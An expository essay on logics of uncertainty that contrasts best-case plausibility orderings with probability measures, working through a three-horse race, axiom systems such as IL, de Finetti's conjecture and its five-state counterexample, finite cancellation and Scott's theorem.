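# Qualitative and quantitative logics of uncertainty: why the same language yields different systems

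## One language and two kinds of model

Logics of uncertainty are formal systems for reasoning about what is likely, what normally happens and what someone believes. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have built them, and most fall into two families. Quantitative systems assign numbers, usually probabilities, to the possibilities, while qualitative systems only rank the possibilities by plausibility.

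Plausibility orderings and probabilities can both interpret the same sentences, such as "rain is at least as likely as snow", but each makes some patterns of argument valid that the other does not. An ordering therefore follows different rules, rather than just giving less detail than the numbers. Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard (2017), in *Preferential Structures for Comparative Probabilistic Reasoning*, call the gap between the standard versions of the two approaches dramatic.

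### The language of relative likelihood

The language starts from simple sentences such as "a wins" and builds longer ones with "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then", as ordinary propositional logic does. It adds one symbol, ≿. For any sentences φ (phi) and ψ (psi), φ ≿ ψ means "φ is at least as likely as ψ". The sign ⊤ stands for a sentence that must be true, such as "a wins or a does not win", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction.

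With ≿, we can define "φ is more likely than ψ", written φ ≻ ψ, as φ ≿ ψ together with the denial of ψ ≿ φ. In *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals*, Holliday and Icard (2013) use the language to model English words such as "probably", reading "probably φ" as φ ≻ not-φ. The sentence ⊥ ≿ φ means that φ is no more likely than the impossible, so φ describes a null event. The language has no numerals or arithmetic, so it has no direct way to write "φ has probability 0.9" or "φ is twice as likely as ψ".

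The grammar allows one comparison inside another, as in "it is at least as likely that (a ≿ b) as that c wins". In the models below, a comparison holds at every state or at none, because which horse wins makes no difference to which was more likely to win. Harrison-Trainor and colleagues use this to turn every nested sentence into an equivalent one without nesting, by splitting it into the case where the inner comparison is true and the case where it is false.

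### Two ways to make a comparison true

A state is one complete way things might be; philosophers also call it a possible world. Suppose horses a, b and c run a race, exactly one will win, and nothing else matters. Then there are three states, one for each winner. An event is the set of states in which some sentence is true. The sentence "b or c wins" corresponds to the event {b, c}, ⊤ to the set of all three states, and ⊥ to the empty set.

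A plausibility ordering, written ≽, ranks the states. It must be reflexive (every state is at least as plausible as itself) and transitive (if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c), but it need not rank every pair. If b runs better on dry ground and c on wet, and nobody has seen a forecast, the ordering may leave b and c unranked rather than tied. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern notes in *Defining Relative Likelihood in Partially-Ordered Preferential Structures* that other writers have read the same relation as "at least as desirable", "at least as normal" or "no more remote from actuality", and that its formal properties hardly change whichever reading is used.

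An ordering of states does not yet settle whether φ ≿ ψ, because φ and ψ may each cover several states. Turning it into an ordering of events, such as A and B, requires a further rule, called a lifting, and there is more than one candidate. If the rule required every state in A to be at least as plausible as every state in B, then "a or b wins" would not count as at least as likely as "a wins" when a is the favourite, because b is less plausible than a. Halpern prefers best-case lifting, which he traces to the philosopher David Lewis. Under this rule, A ≿ B when every state in B is matched by some state in A that is at least as plausible, and one state in A may match many in B. If there are finitely many states and the ordering ranks them all, this amounts to comparing the best state in A with the best state in B. Halpern says he chose the rule for its links with default reasoning, and that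 intuitions about how to lift an ordering do not seem well developed.

A probability measure μ (mu) gives each event a number from 0 to 1, with 0 for the empty set and 1 for the set of all states. When A and B have no state in common, μ(A or B) = μ(A) + μ(B), a condition known as finite additivity. Because μ applies directly to events, no lifting is necessary, and φ ≿ ψ is true exactly when the event for φ is at least as probable as the event for ψ.

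### The three-horse race

Suppose that in a three-horse race, a plausibility ordering ranks a strictly above b and c as the winner, with b and c level, and a probability model assigns 0.4 to a and 0.3 each to b and c. The two models agree on every pair of single horses. In each model, is "a wins" at least as likely as "b or c wins"?

Under best-case lifting the answer is yes. The event {b, c} contains two states, and a is at least as plausible as each of them. With probabilities the answer is no, because 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and 0.6 is more than 0.4. Here are all eight events of the race:

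| Event | Level under best-case lifting | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, b or c wins | top | 1.0 |
| a or b wins | top | 0.7 |
| a or c wins | top | 0.7 |
| b or c wins | middle | 0.6 |
| a wins | top | 0.4 |
| b wins | middle | 0.3 |
| c wins | middle | 0.3 |
| no horse wins | bottom | 0 |

Best-case lifting sorts events into only three levels. Every event that includes a is in the top level, so "a wins" ranks equal to "some horse wins", which is certain. Because "b or c wins" is the negation of "a wins", a will probably win under best-case lifting but will probably lose under the probability model.

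Other probabilities besides 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 also fit the ordering. If b and c each have probability p, then a has probability 1 − 2p. Horse a is the strict favourite whenever p is below 1/3, but it is at least as likely as b and c together only if 1 − 2p ≥ 2p, that is, if p is at most 1/4. With 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the answer is yes in both models. So best-case lifting settles the question about "b or c", which the ranking of single horses leaves open. Holliday and Icard make the same objection about four states, a, b, c and d, ranked in descending order. In their view, it is a mistake to conclude from this ranking that {a} is more likely than {b, c}, since the ranking is consistent with {b, c} being more likely.

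### What it takes for two logics to differ

Two gamblers who assign different probabilities will disagree about particular races, but they may still reason by exactly the same rules, so a disagreement about one race does not show a difference in logic. To find such a difference, one has to look at all models of a kind together. A sentence is valid in a class of models if it is true at every state of every model in the class, and two logics differ when some sentence is valid in one class and not in the other. The comparison "(a or b) ≿ a" is valid in both classes, while "a ≿ (b or c)" is valid in neither, since even under best-case lifting it fails when b is the favourite.

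The union principle is such a sentence: if A ≿ B and A ≿ C, then A ≿ (B or C). It is valid under best-case lifting, because every state in "B or C" is already in B or in C, so A contains a state ranked at least as high. It is invalid for probabilities, and the race is a counterexample. A has probability 0.4 and B and C have 0.3 each, so both premises are true, but "B or C" has 0.6, so the conclusion is false. One counterexample is enough to show that a sentence is invalid, whereas showing that it is valid takes a proof that covers every model. Changing the probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would therefore make the principle true of that race but still not valid.

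Conversely, some patterns that are valid for probabilities fail when we compare propositions by their best cases. One is "if ψ ≿ φ, and probably φ, then probably ψ". If φ has a probability above one half, and ψ has at least as much, then ψ is above one half as well. But suppose a and b are joint favourites, ahead of c, and we compare by best cases. "a wins" is at least as likely as "a or b wins", because a is at least as plausible as either. "a or b wins" is more likely than its denial, "c wins". Yet "a wins" is not more likely than its denial, "b or c wins", because b is as plausible as a. Holliday and Icard include this pattern in a list of intuitively valid ones, most of which they take from the philosopher Seth Yalcin. So neither logic is a stronger version of the other.

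Best-case comparison and probability both satisfy the four conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Prominent Approaches for Representing Uncertain Inferences* gives as the weakest in use: a tautology is more plausible than a contradiction, logically equivalent sentences are interchangeable, a sentence is at least as plausible as anything that entails it, and the relation is transitive. Nir Friedman and Halpern, in *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*, generalize probability spaces by letting events take values from any partially ordered set, rather than only numbers.

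Changing the class of models can change the logic. Comparability, the principle that of any two events one is at least as likely as the other, is valid for single probability measures. It is also valid under best-case lifting if every ordering has to rank all states, but it fails if orderings can leave b and c unranked. Models that look quite different can also have the same logic. For example, the race can be replaced by ten states of equal weight, with a winning in four and b and c in three each. Comparing events by counting states then gives the same results as the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The logician Wiebe van der Hoek proved in 1996 that counting finitely many states and comparing by a single probability measure have exactly the same logic, a theorem that Harrison-Trainor and colleagues restate.

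Nobody can inspect all models one at a time, so logicians look for axioms and rules that prove the valid sentences. A proof system is sound for a class of models if it proves only sentences that are valid there, and complete if it proves all of them. For example, ordinary propositional logic with two extra axioms, φ ≿ φ and the transitivity of ≿, is sound for both kinds of model but complete for neither. It cannot prove "(a or b) ≿ a", which is valid in both, because the two axioms would still be true if ≿ meant "is the same sentence as", while "(a or b) ≿ a" would be false. Adding the union principle as a third axiom makes the system unsound for probability.

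Holliday and Icard argue that completeness theorems deserve more attention from linguists, because they show what a theory of "at least as likely as" predicts by giving a short list of principles from which all the others follow. Halpern has such a theorem for best-case lifting, with the union principle as the central axiom, and Krister Segerberg and Peter Gärdenfors proved one for probability in the 1970s.

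### Where the two readings come from

People said that one thing was likelier than another for millennia before they had numerical probabilities. The mathematical study of such comparisons is recent. In *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) say it began in earnest after Andrei Kolmogorov set out the modern axioms of probability in 1933. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that comparative judgments are more fundamental than numerical ones. Ibeling and colleagues also report a practical argument for this view, that people can make comparisons directly and that their comparisons seem to be steadier over time than their numerical estimates.

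The American mathematician B. O. Koopman (1940), in *The Bases of Probability*, built his theory on the relation "not more probable than". He required the comparisons that one person accepts at one moment to be consistent with each other, but he did not require different people to accept the same comparisons. He also allowed some pairs to remain incomparable. Numbers can then be derived by comparing an event with sets of tickets from a lottery with n equally likely tickets. As n grows, the size of the largest set that is no more probable than the event, divided by n, approaches the event's lower probability. The size of the smallest set that is at least as probable, divided by n, approaches its upper probability. If someone ranks "a wins" above any 35 tickets in a hundred and below any 45, and cannot rank it against anything in between, its lower probability is 0.35 and its upper probability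 is 0.45. If the two coincide, Koopman calls the event "appraisable" and takes the common value as its probability. His basic relation uses no numbers, but his axioms lead to probabilities that add, so the logic of his theory belongs with the quantitative side.

Best-case lifting began with the question of when a counterfactual is true, which Lewis takes up in *Philosophical Papers*. Roughly, "if Albert had come to the party, he would not have brought Betty" is true if Albert comes without Betty in the worlds most similar to ours among those where he comes. Lewis thought it questionable to assume that anyone can measure the similarity of worlds in numbers, so he used nested sets of worlds, which he called spheres. He then used the same ordering of worlds and the best-case rule to define comparative possibility, a relation between propositions. Comparative possibility requires no addition,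 because a proposition with ten remote ways of being true is only as close as the nearest of them. Halpern, in his logic, and the linguist Angelika Kratzer, in her account of English modal words, later applied the rule to likelihood.

### "If a, then normally x" and "x is believed"

Default conditionals are also interpreted differently in the two kinds of model. A default conditional, written a |~ x, means "if a, then normally x", and further information may overturn the conclusion. For example, if it rained overnight, then normally the course is soft, but perhaps not if it was covered. With a plausibility ordering, the conditional is true when x holds in the most plausible states where a holds. The usual counterpart with probabilities is threshold inference, which requires the probability of x given a to be at least some fixed number t.

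Likewise, "x is believed" can mean either that x holds in all the most plausible states or that its probability is at least t. In the horse example, the most plausible state is the one in which a wins, so under the first definition a is believed to win. Under the second, with t = 0.6, a is believed to lose, because "a wins" has a probability of only 0.4 while "b or c wins" has a probability of 0.6.

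## Ranking events by their most plausible cases

Best-case lifting defines the reach of an event A as the set of all states s such that some state in A is at least as plausible as s. Then A ≿ B holds exactly when the reach of A contains all of B.

Harrison-Trainor and colleagues state the same rule using a function that maps each B-state to its match in A. They call such a function inflationary because it never maps a state to one lower in the ordering.

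### The race, pair by pair

In the three-horse race, a is the favourite and b and c are equally plausible winners. The reach of {a} is all three states. The reach of {b} is {b, c}, because c is no more plausible than b, while a is more plausible. The middle column of the table gives the reach of every event in this race. The right-hand column is for a race in which a is still the favourite but b and c are unranked against each other, for instance because one runs better on dry ground and the other on wet.

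| Event A | Reach of A, b and c level | Reach of A, b and c unranked |
|---|---|---|
| {a}, {a, b}, {a, c} or {a, b, c} | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| {b, c} | b, c | b, c |
| {b} | b, c | b |
| {c} | b, c | c |
| no horse wins | nothing | nothing |

Eight events make 64 ordered pairs, counting each event paired with itself, and the middle column determines whether the relation holds for each pair. Each of the four events containing a is at least as likely as all eight events, which gives 32 pairs. Each of {b}, {c} and {b, c} is at least as likely as the four events without a, which adds 12. The empty event is at least as likely only as itself, which adds one. So the relation holds in 45 pairs and fails in 19. For instance, {b, c} ≿ {a} fails because neither b nor c is as plausible as a, while {b} ≿ {b, c} holds because b is at least as plausible as c.

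Holliday and Icard also apply the rule to every event in their example of four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, ranked from most to least plausible. Eight of the 16 events contain *a*, and they all tie at the top. The four events whose most plausible state is *b* rank next, followed by the two whose most plausible state is *c*, then {*d*}, then the empty event. Whenever one state is more plausible than all the others, half of all events tie with the certain event.

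### The system IL

Harrison-Trainor and colleagues call the logic of this rule IL, for "inflationary lifting". It contains all the tautologies of propositional logic and two rules. Modus ponens allows the step from φ and "if φ then ψ" to ψ. Necessitation allows the step from a theorem φ to the theorem φ ≿ ⊤. There are six axioms, in which χ (chi) is a third arbitrary sentence:

| Label | Axiom |
|---|---|
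| L1, reflexivity | φ ≿ φ |
| L2, inclusion | if ⊥ ≿ (ψ and not-φ), then φ ≿ ψ |
| L3, transitivity | if φ ≿ ψ and ψ ≿ χ, then φ ≿ χ |
| L4, union | if φ ≿ ψ and φ ≿ χ, then φ ≿ (ψ or χ) |
| I1 | if φ ≿ ψ, then (φ ≿ ψ) ≿ ⊤ |
| I2 | if not (φ ≿ ψ), then (not (φ ≿ ψ)) ≿ ⊤ |

L1 holds because every state is as plausible as itself, so an event always lies inside its own reach. L2 holds because the reach of the empty event is empty. If ⊥ ≿ (ψ and not-φ), then no state makes ψ true and φ false, so every ψ-state is a φ-state and lies in the reach of φ. L3 holds because ≽ is transitive. If the reach of φ includes every ψ-state and the reach of ψ includes every χ-state, then the reach of φ includes every χ-state. L4, the union principle, holds because if two sets lie inside the reach of φ, so does their union. I1 and I2 hold because a comparison is true at every state or at none. If φ ≿ ψ is true,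 it is true at every state, so the event that it is true is at least as likely as ⊤.

The ordering in the models may leave out some states, which comparisons then ignore, and this matters for L2. For example, a horse may have been scratched even though its victory is still logically possible. If the ordering leaves out the states where it wins, "the scratched horse wins" is a null event, even though it is true in those states.

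The axioms imply that if φ is at least as likely as its negation, then φ is at least as likely as every sentence. By L1, φ ≿ φ, so by L4, φ is at least as likely as "φ or not-φ". That sentence is certain, and nothing is more likely than a certainty, so the result follows by L3. In a race between two evenly matched horses, IL therefore makes "b wins" as likely as "some horse wins". Holliday and Icard list this pattern among those that a theory of "at least as likely as" ought to reject, and it fails for probabilities, as a fair coin shows.

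### Completeness

Harrison-Trainor and colleagues credit the completeness theorem for IL to Halpern's 2003 textbook, but the axioms they print are slightly too weak for the theorem. Under a probability measure, χ ≿ ⊤ means that χ has probability 1. Under best-case lifting it means less, since "a wins" ≿ ⊤ is true in the race although b may win. I1 and I2 therefore fail to express the fact that motivates them, that a comparison never varies from state to state. All six axioms would remain true if each state had its own ordering with that state at the top, and a comparison could then hold at one state and fail at another.

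We can repair this by expressing certainty in a sentence as the claim that its negation is null. I1 becomes "if φ ≿ ψ, then ⊥ ≿ not (φ ≿ ψ)", and I2 becomes "if not (φ ≿ ψ), then ⊥ ≿ (φ ≿ ψ)". Necessitation becomes the rule that whenever the system proves not-φ, it also proves ⊥ ≿ φ. This rule also guarantees that logically equivalent sentences have the same rank. The system also needs the axiom not (⊥ ≿ ⊤), because the printed axioms would all be true if every comparison were true. Holliday and Icard's closely related system, WJR, includes this axiom.

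With these changes, a proof of completeness is short. We must show that any sentence that cannot be refuted in the system is true in some model. Such a sentence contains finitely many simple sentences, so it distinguishes finitely many outcomes, and the splitting trick lets us assume that it contains no nested comparisons. We can extend it, without contradiction, to a description that settles every comparison between events. We then define the reach of each event A as the set of outcomes x for which the description contains A ≿ {x}. The axioms ensure that the description contains A ≿ B exactly when B lies inside the reach of A. L4 is the most important axiom here, because it lets us combine the comparisons A ≿ {x} for each outcome x in B into A ≿ B.

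We still need states and an ordering that produce these reaches. For each event C that equals its own reach, we create a group of states, one for each outcome outside C. States in the same group are equally plausible, and states in different groups are not ranked against each other. Then A ≿ B holds under best-case lifting exactly when every group that contains a state with an outcome in B also contains a state with an outcome in A.

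This recovers the original description. Suppose x is in the reach of A, and some group, built from C, contains an x-state but no A-state. Then A lies in C, so the reach of A, including x, also lies in C. But the group contains only outcomes outside C, so it cannot contain an x-state. Conversely, if x is not in the reach of A, the group built from the reach of A contains an x-state but no A-state, so A ≿ {x} fails, as required.

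In the race with b and c level, the events identical to their own reach are the empty event, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. They produce one group with states for a, b and c, one with a state for a alone, and one that is empty. "b wins" is at least as likely as "c wins", because the only group containing a c-state also contains a b-state. But "b wins" is not at least as likely as "a wins", because the second group contains an a-state and no b-state.

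### When some states are unranked

Everything so far holds even if the ordering leaves some pairs of states unranked, since no step in the arguments for the axioms requires every pair to be ranked. Leaving b and c unranked removes just four of the 45 pairs of events from the relation: neither {b} nor {c} is still at least as likely as the other or as {b, c}.

The difficulty starts with "more likely than". Halpern points out that it can be defined from an ordering of states in two ways. Under the standard definition, already used here for ≻, A is more likely than B when A ≿ B and not B ≿ A. The alternative requires instead that A is not empty and that every state in B has a strictly more plausible state in A.

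Suppose a has withdrawn, leaving b and c, unranked against each other. Under the standard method, "b or c wins" is more likely than "b wins", because {b, c} contains a case at least as plausible as b, while {b} contains none at least as plausible as c. Under the alternative it is not more likely, because that would require b or c to be strictly more plausible than b, and neither is.

The two methods also obey different laws. By the standard method, "b or c wins" is more likely than "b wins" and more likely than "c wins". If the strict relation obeyed the union principle, "b or c wins" would have to be more likely than itself, which is absurd. The strict version of the union principle therefore fails for the standard method. It survives under the alternative, along with a stronger law that Halpern calls the qualitative property:

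If (A or B) is more likely than C, and (A or C) is more likely than B, then A is more likely than (B or C).

When there are finitely many states, the argument for the alternative method is short. For any state in B or C, there is a state u in B or C that is at least as plausible, and no state in B or C is more plausible than u. If u is in B, then by the second premise some state in A or C is strictly more plausible than u. That state cannot be in C, because nothing in C is more plausible than u, so it is in A. If u is in C, the same reasoning applies with the first premise.

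Lewis's axioms for the strict relation rely on transitivity and the union principle. They suffice when the ordering ranks all states, but Halpern shows that they do not suffice otherwise. His counterexample is a relation on the events over three states in which {a, b} is more likely than {c}, {a, c} is more likely than {b}, and {a, b, c} is more likely than {b}, {c} and {b, c}. No other pairs are related. This relation is transitive and obeys the union principle, but it violates the qualitative property, which would require {a} to be more likely than {b, c}. Halpern's complete system for "more likely than" takes the qualitative property as its central axiom. He prefers the alternative method because of its connection with default conditionals.

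With partial orderings, we must also distinguish states that agree on who wins. Suppose a is more likely to win than c on dry ground, b is more likely to win than c on wet ground, and no other comparisons are settled. We need two states in which c wins, one dry and one wet. By the alternative method, "a or b wins" is then more likely than "c wins", although neither "a wins" nor "b wins" is more likely than "c wins". This could not happen if c had only one state, because any state more likely than it would be one where a wins or one where b wins, and that horse alone would then be more likely to win than c. Halpern proves that one state for each combination of truth values is always enough when the ordering ranks every pair. For both partial and total orderings, deciding whether a sentence of his language is valid is no harder, in the standard classification of computational problems, than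 deciding whether a sentence is a propositional tautology.

By the union principle for the strict relation, if a is more plausible than each of a thousand other states, then {a} is more likely than all thousand together. Halpern therefore suggests that "more likely" here is perhaps better understood as "much more likely".

### Lewis's comparative possibility

Lewis assumed that any two worlds are comparable in their closeness to the actual one, so he did not have to choose between the two strict relations. Suppose A ≿ B but not B ≿ A. Then A contains a state that no state in B matches or exceeds in plausibility. If the ordering ranks every pair, that state must be strictly more plausible than every state in B, so A and B also satisfy the alternative definition.

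Lewis calls A more possible than B when some A-world is closer to ours than any B-world is. He could then define the counterfactual "if A were the case, C would be" as true when "A and C" is more possible than "A and not C", or when A is not possible at all. So the counterfactual about Albert and Betty is true if his coming without her is more possible than his coming with her.

This definition works even when no A-world is closest. Lewis's example was the supposition that he was over seven feet tall. However close to seven feet he is in one such world, there is another in which he is closer still. Under a definition that used only the closest worlds, any conclusion would follow, because there are none. Under comparative possibility, however, "If he were over seven feet tall, he would be under eight" is true, provided that some world in which he is barely over seven feet is closer than every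 world in which he is eight feet or more.

Infinite sets require the same care in Halpern's setting. If each of the states w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on is strictly less plausible than the next, the alternative method as stated above would make the whole set more likely than itself. Halpern therefore adds the requirement that no state in B be more plausible than the state in A that beats a given B-state.

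According to the logician Pizzi, Lewis was not fully satisfied with any of his axiom systems for counterfactuals and leaned towards one that took comparative possibility as its basic notion. His official logic, VC, includes centering, the condition that each world is closer to itself than any other world is. Centering is reasonable for similarity but not for likelihood, because it would make the actual winner of every race the most plausible winner, however unlikely that win had been.

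### Possibility measures

A possibility measure assigns each state a number from 0 to 1, and the possibility of an event is the highest number among its states. For infinite events, it is the least number that none of the states exceeds. The set of all states must have possibility 1. In the race, suppose a has possibility 1 and b and c have 0.5 each. Then "b or c wins" has possibility 0.5, whereas probabilities of 0.5 each would add up to 1. The possibility of a union is the larger of the possibilities of its two events, so if neither B nor C has a higher possibility than A, their union doesn't either, and the union principle holds. A logic can therefore use numbers and still validate this principle, as plausibility orderings do.

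These comparisons depend only on the order of the numbers and on which of them are 0. Changing 1, 0.5, 0.5 to 1, 0.01, 0.01 leaves every comparison between events the same, but changing them to 1, 0, 0 would not, since b and c would become null. Conversely, we can turn any ranking of finitely many states into a possibility measure by giving higher numbers to more plausible states. So with finitely many states, possibility measures and total plausibility orderings under best-case lifting yield the same comparisons.

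In *A modal analysis of possibility theory*, Fariñas del Cerro and Herzig (1991) proved the corresponding result about logics, that the logic of qualitative possibility is the system Lewis had called VN. VN is Lewis's basic logic, without centering but with the requirement that not everything is null. Halpern reports that their axioms, too, needed a correction, replacing the axiom that a tautology is at least as possible as any sentence with the axiom that any sentence is at least as possible as a contradiction.

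"a wins" and "some horse wins" both have possibility 1, so possibility alone cannot distinguish a favourite from a certainty. Possibility theory adds a second number, the certainty (or necessity) of an event, which is 1 minus the possibility of its denial. "Some horse wins" has certainty 1. "a wins" has certainty 0.5, because its denial has possibility 0.5, and "b wins" has certainty 0.

This pair of numbers can also represent ignorance, which a single probability measure cannot do, as Dubois and Prade (1994) argue in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*. Suppose we know only that one of the three horses will win. Six events are then neither certain nor impossible: each horse winning, and each pair containing the winner. Dubois and Prade hold that all six are equally unknown and should receive the same value. But if "a wins" and "b or c wins" have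 the same probability, it must be 0.5. The same holds for b and c, so the three probabilities add up to 1.5 when they should add up to 1. If each horse has possibility 1 instead, all six events have possibility 1 and certainty 0.

A defender of probability can deny that the six events deserve equal treatment, since "b or c wins" covers two of the three ways the race can end. Dubois and Prade answer that this count depends on how one describes the situation. If we split "a wins" into "a wins narrowly" and "a wins easily", the race can end in four ways, and a wins in two of them. This is a good reason not to derive probabilities from counting alone, but a weaker reason to give up probability altogether, because a set of probability measures can represent the same ignorance by letting each horse's probability of winning range from 0 to 1.

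## Ranking events by their probability

Suppose someone ranks all eight events of the three-horse race from least to most likely without using numbers. A probability measure μ agrees with the ranking if A ≿ B holds exactly when μ(A) ≥ μ(B). Many rankings have an agreeing measure, but the one that best-case lifting produces for the race does not. It ranks "a wins" equal to "some horse wins", so a would need probability 1, but it also ranks "b wins" above the impossible event, so b would need a probability above 0.

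An axiom system for the probabilistic reading of "at least as likely as" must capture what all rankings with an agreeing probability measure have in common. Delgrande, Renne and Sack (2019) call this a surprisingly difficult and subtle problem in *The Logic of Qualitative Probability*.

### De Finetti's axioms

De Finetti proposed four conditions:

- Comparability: for any events A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
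- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Non-triviality: every event is at least as likely as the impossible event, and the impossible event is not at least as likely as the certain one.
- Quasi-additivity: A ≿ B exactly when (A without B) ≿ (B without A).

Probabilities satisfy quasi-additivity because μ(A) and μ(B) both include the probability of the states that A and B share, and subtracting the same amount from both leaves the comparison unchanged. Equivalently, adding an event C to both sides of a comparison never changes it, provided that C overlaps neither side. Best-case lifting satisfies the other three axioms when the ordering ranks all states, but it violates quasi-additivity. In the race, {a} ≿ {a, b} is true, but removing the shared state a leaves the false comparison ∅ ≿ {b}, where ∅ is the impossible event.

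Quasi-additivity and transitivity together let us add comparisons. If A ≿ B and C ≿ D, then (A or C) ≿ (B or D), provided that A does not overlap C and B does not overlap D. We can prove this by adding the part of C outside B to both sides of A ≿ B, and the part of B outside C to both sides of C ≿ D. The right side of the first result and the left side of the second are both "B or C", so transitivity combines the two results into one comparison. Adding the overlap of B and C to both sides of that comparison gives the conclusion.

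Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, describes how de Finetti came to his conjecture. In the 1930s he derived numerical probabilities from comparisons by assuming an unlimited supply of extra, equally likely events, much as Koopman later used lottery tickets. De Finetti then turned to a theory based on betting. In 1949 his friend, the mathematician George Pólya, argued that numbers should play little part in modelling belief. De Finetti replied with a theory of finitely many states and no extra events, and conjectured that every ranking that obeys his axioms has an agreeing measure.

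### Five states without a measure

Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959, in *Intuitive Probability on Finite Sets*. Their counterexample has five states, numbered 1 to 5, and rests on four comparisons. We write A ≺ B when B is more likely than A, and A ≈ B when the two are equally likely.

| Less likely event | More likely event |
|---|---|
| {4} | {1, 3} |
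| {2, 3} | {1, 4} |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} |
| {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} |

States 1, 3 and 4 each occur twice in each column, and states 2 and 5 each occur once in each column. If the states had probabilities p₁ to p₅ that agreed with the comparisons, the left column would have a smaller total than the right. But both columns add up to 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅, so no such probabilities exist.

The four comparisons refute de Finetti only if they also belong to a complete ranking of all 32 events that obeys his axioms. Maclagan's *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n* lists such a ranking and shows that it is one step away from a ranking with a measure. The ranking with a measure orders events by their total weight, where states 1 to 5 weigh 7, 16, 10, 20 and 22. Dividing the weights by their sum, 75, turns them into probabilities, so this ranking obeys all the axioms. The last three comparisons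 in the table are true in it, each by one unit (26 against 27, 29 against 30, and 37 against 38). The comparison in the top row is false, because {4} weighs 20 and {1, 3} weighs 17.

Now reverse that comparison, along with every comparison that results from adding the same states to both sides:

| States added to both sides | Weight of {1, 3} with them | Weight of {4} with them |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17 | 20 |
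| 2 | 33 | 36 |
| 5 | 39 | 42 |
| 2 and 5 | 55 | 58 |

No event has a weight strictly between the two numbers in any row, so each reversal swaps two neighbours in the ranking. The result is still a complete ranking from least to most likely, with the impossible event at the bottom, and it is still quasi-additive. Quasi-additivity requires two comparisons to agree only if they reduce to the same pair of events when we remove the shared states, and the four rows contain every comparison that reduces to {1, 3} against {4}. So the new ranking satisfies all of de Finetti's axioms and contains all four comparisons in the first table.

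As statements about probabilities, the first two comparisons add up to p₂ < 2p₁, and the last two add up to 2p₁ < p₂. Each inequality is consistent on its own, but together they contradict each other. De Finetti's axioms miss the contradiction. They cannot derive either inequality, because in each pair of comparisons state 1 occurs in two events on the same side, and an event cannot contain a state twice.

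### How many states it takes

A counterexample needs at least five states. With three states and no ties, we can number the states from least to most likely, and the axioms then leave only one question open, whether {3} is more likely than {1, 2}. Both answers have measures, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for yes, and 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45 for no. For larger numbers of states Maclagan reports computer counts of the rankings without ties, treating two rankings as the same if they differ only in how we number the states:

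| States | Rankings that obey de Finetti's axioms | Those with an agreeing measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 5 | 546 | 516 | 95% |
| 6 | 169,444 | 124,187 | 73% |
| 7 | 560,043,206 | 214,580,603 | 38% |

The five-state ranking is one of 30 that satisfy de Finetti's conditions but agree with no probability measure. Those 30 are a minority of the five-state rankings that satisfy the conditions, but with seven states, most such rankings agree with no measure. Maclagan asks whether the share that agree with a measure tends to zero as the number of states grows.

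### Finite cancellation

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing condition. Take two lists of events of the same length, A₁ to Aₙ and B₁ to Bₙ. The lists are balanced if every state belongs to exactly as many events in the first list as in the second. Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko (2011), in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders*, describe balance as a trade, in which the events in one list exchange states among themselves until they become the events in the other. Finite cancellation is the following principle, with one axiom for each length n:

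If the two lists are balanced, and Aᵢ ≿ Bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, then Bₙ ≿ Aₙ.

The principle is sound for probabilities. The probabilities of the A-events add up to the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the number of A-events that contain it. By balance, each state is in as many B-events as A-events, so the probabilities of the B-events have the same sum. If every A-event before the last is at least as probable as its partner, the last A-event cannot be more probable than its partner, because then the A-events would have the larger sum.

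Transitivity and quasi-additivity are instances of this principle with short lists. For transitivity, the lists are ⟨A, B, C⟩ and ⟨B, C, A⟩, which are balanced because they contain the same events. From A ≿ B and B ≿ C, the principle gives A ≿ C. For quasi-additivity, the lists are ⟨A, (B without A)⟩ and ⟨B, (A without B)⟩. Every state in A or B occurs once in each list, so these lists are balanced too. From A ≿ B, the principle gives (A without B) ≿ (B without A), and a similar pair of lists gives the converse.

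The five-state ranking violates finite cancellation for lists of four events. Let the A-events be {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {3, 4} and {2, 5}, and let the B-events be {4}, {2, 3}, {1, 5} and {1, 3, 4}. The lists are balanced, and each of the first three A-events ranks at least as high as the corresponding B-event. Finite cancellation therefore requires {1, 3, 4} ≿ {2, 5}, but the ranking places {2, 5} strictly above {1, 3, 4}.

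It is less obvious why a person's beliefs should obey the principle. Snow gives a betting argument. For each of several pairs of events, a person chooses one event and receives $1 if it occurs. Someone with the five-state ranking would choose {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {3, 4} and {2, 5}, and would consider each a better bet than the event rejected for it. But the four chosen bets together pay $2 in states 1, 3 and 4 and $1 in states 2 and 5, and so do the four rejected ones. The person therefore expects one set of bets to do better than another that always pays the same.

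Snow grants that this is a failure at a particular task, not a general failure of rationality. The argument also assumes that four separate preferences add up to a preference for the whole portfolio. Someone who judges likelihood by the most plausible cases has no reason to accept that, so the argument is unlikely to persuade people who don't already accept probability.

### Scott's theorem

In 1964 Dana Scott gave a simpler proof that, for finitely many states, a ranking of events has an agreeing measure exactly when it satisfies comparability, non-triviality and finite cancellation for every length n.

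Each comparison between events is a linear inequality in the unknown probabilities of the states. A ≿ B means that the probabilities of the states in A add up to at least as much as those in B, and A ≻ B means that they add up to more. In the race with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the ranking of events gives p_b = p_c, p_a > p_b and p_b + p_c > p_a. Every p_b between 1/4 and 1/3 satisfies these conditions, so a complete ranking of the events leaves a range of measures open. For rankings without ties, Chevyrev and colleagues describe such ranges geometrically as regions with flat boundaries in the space of all measures.

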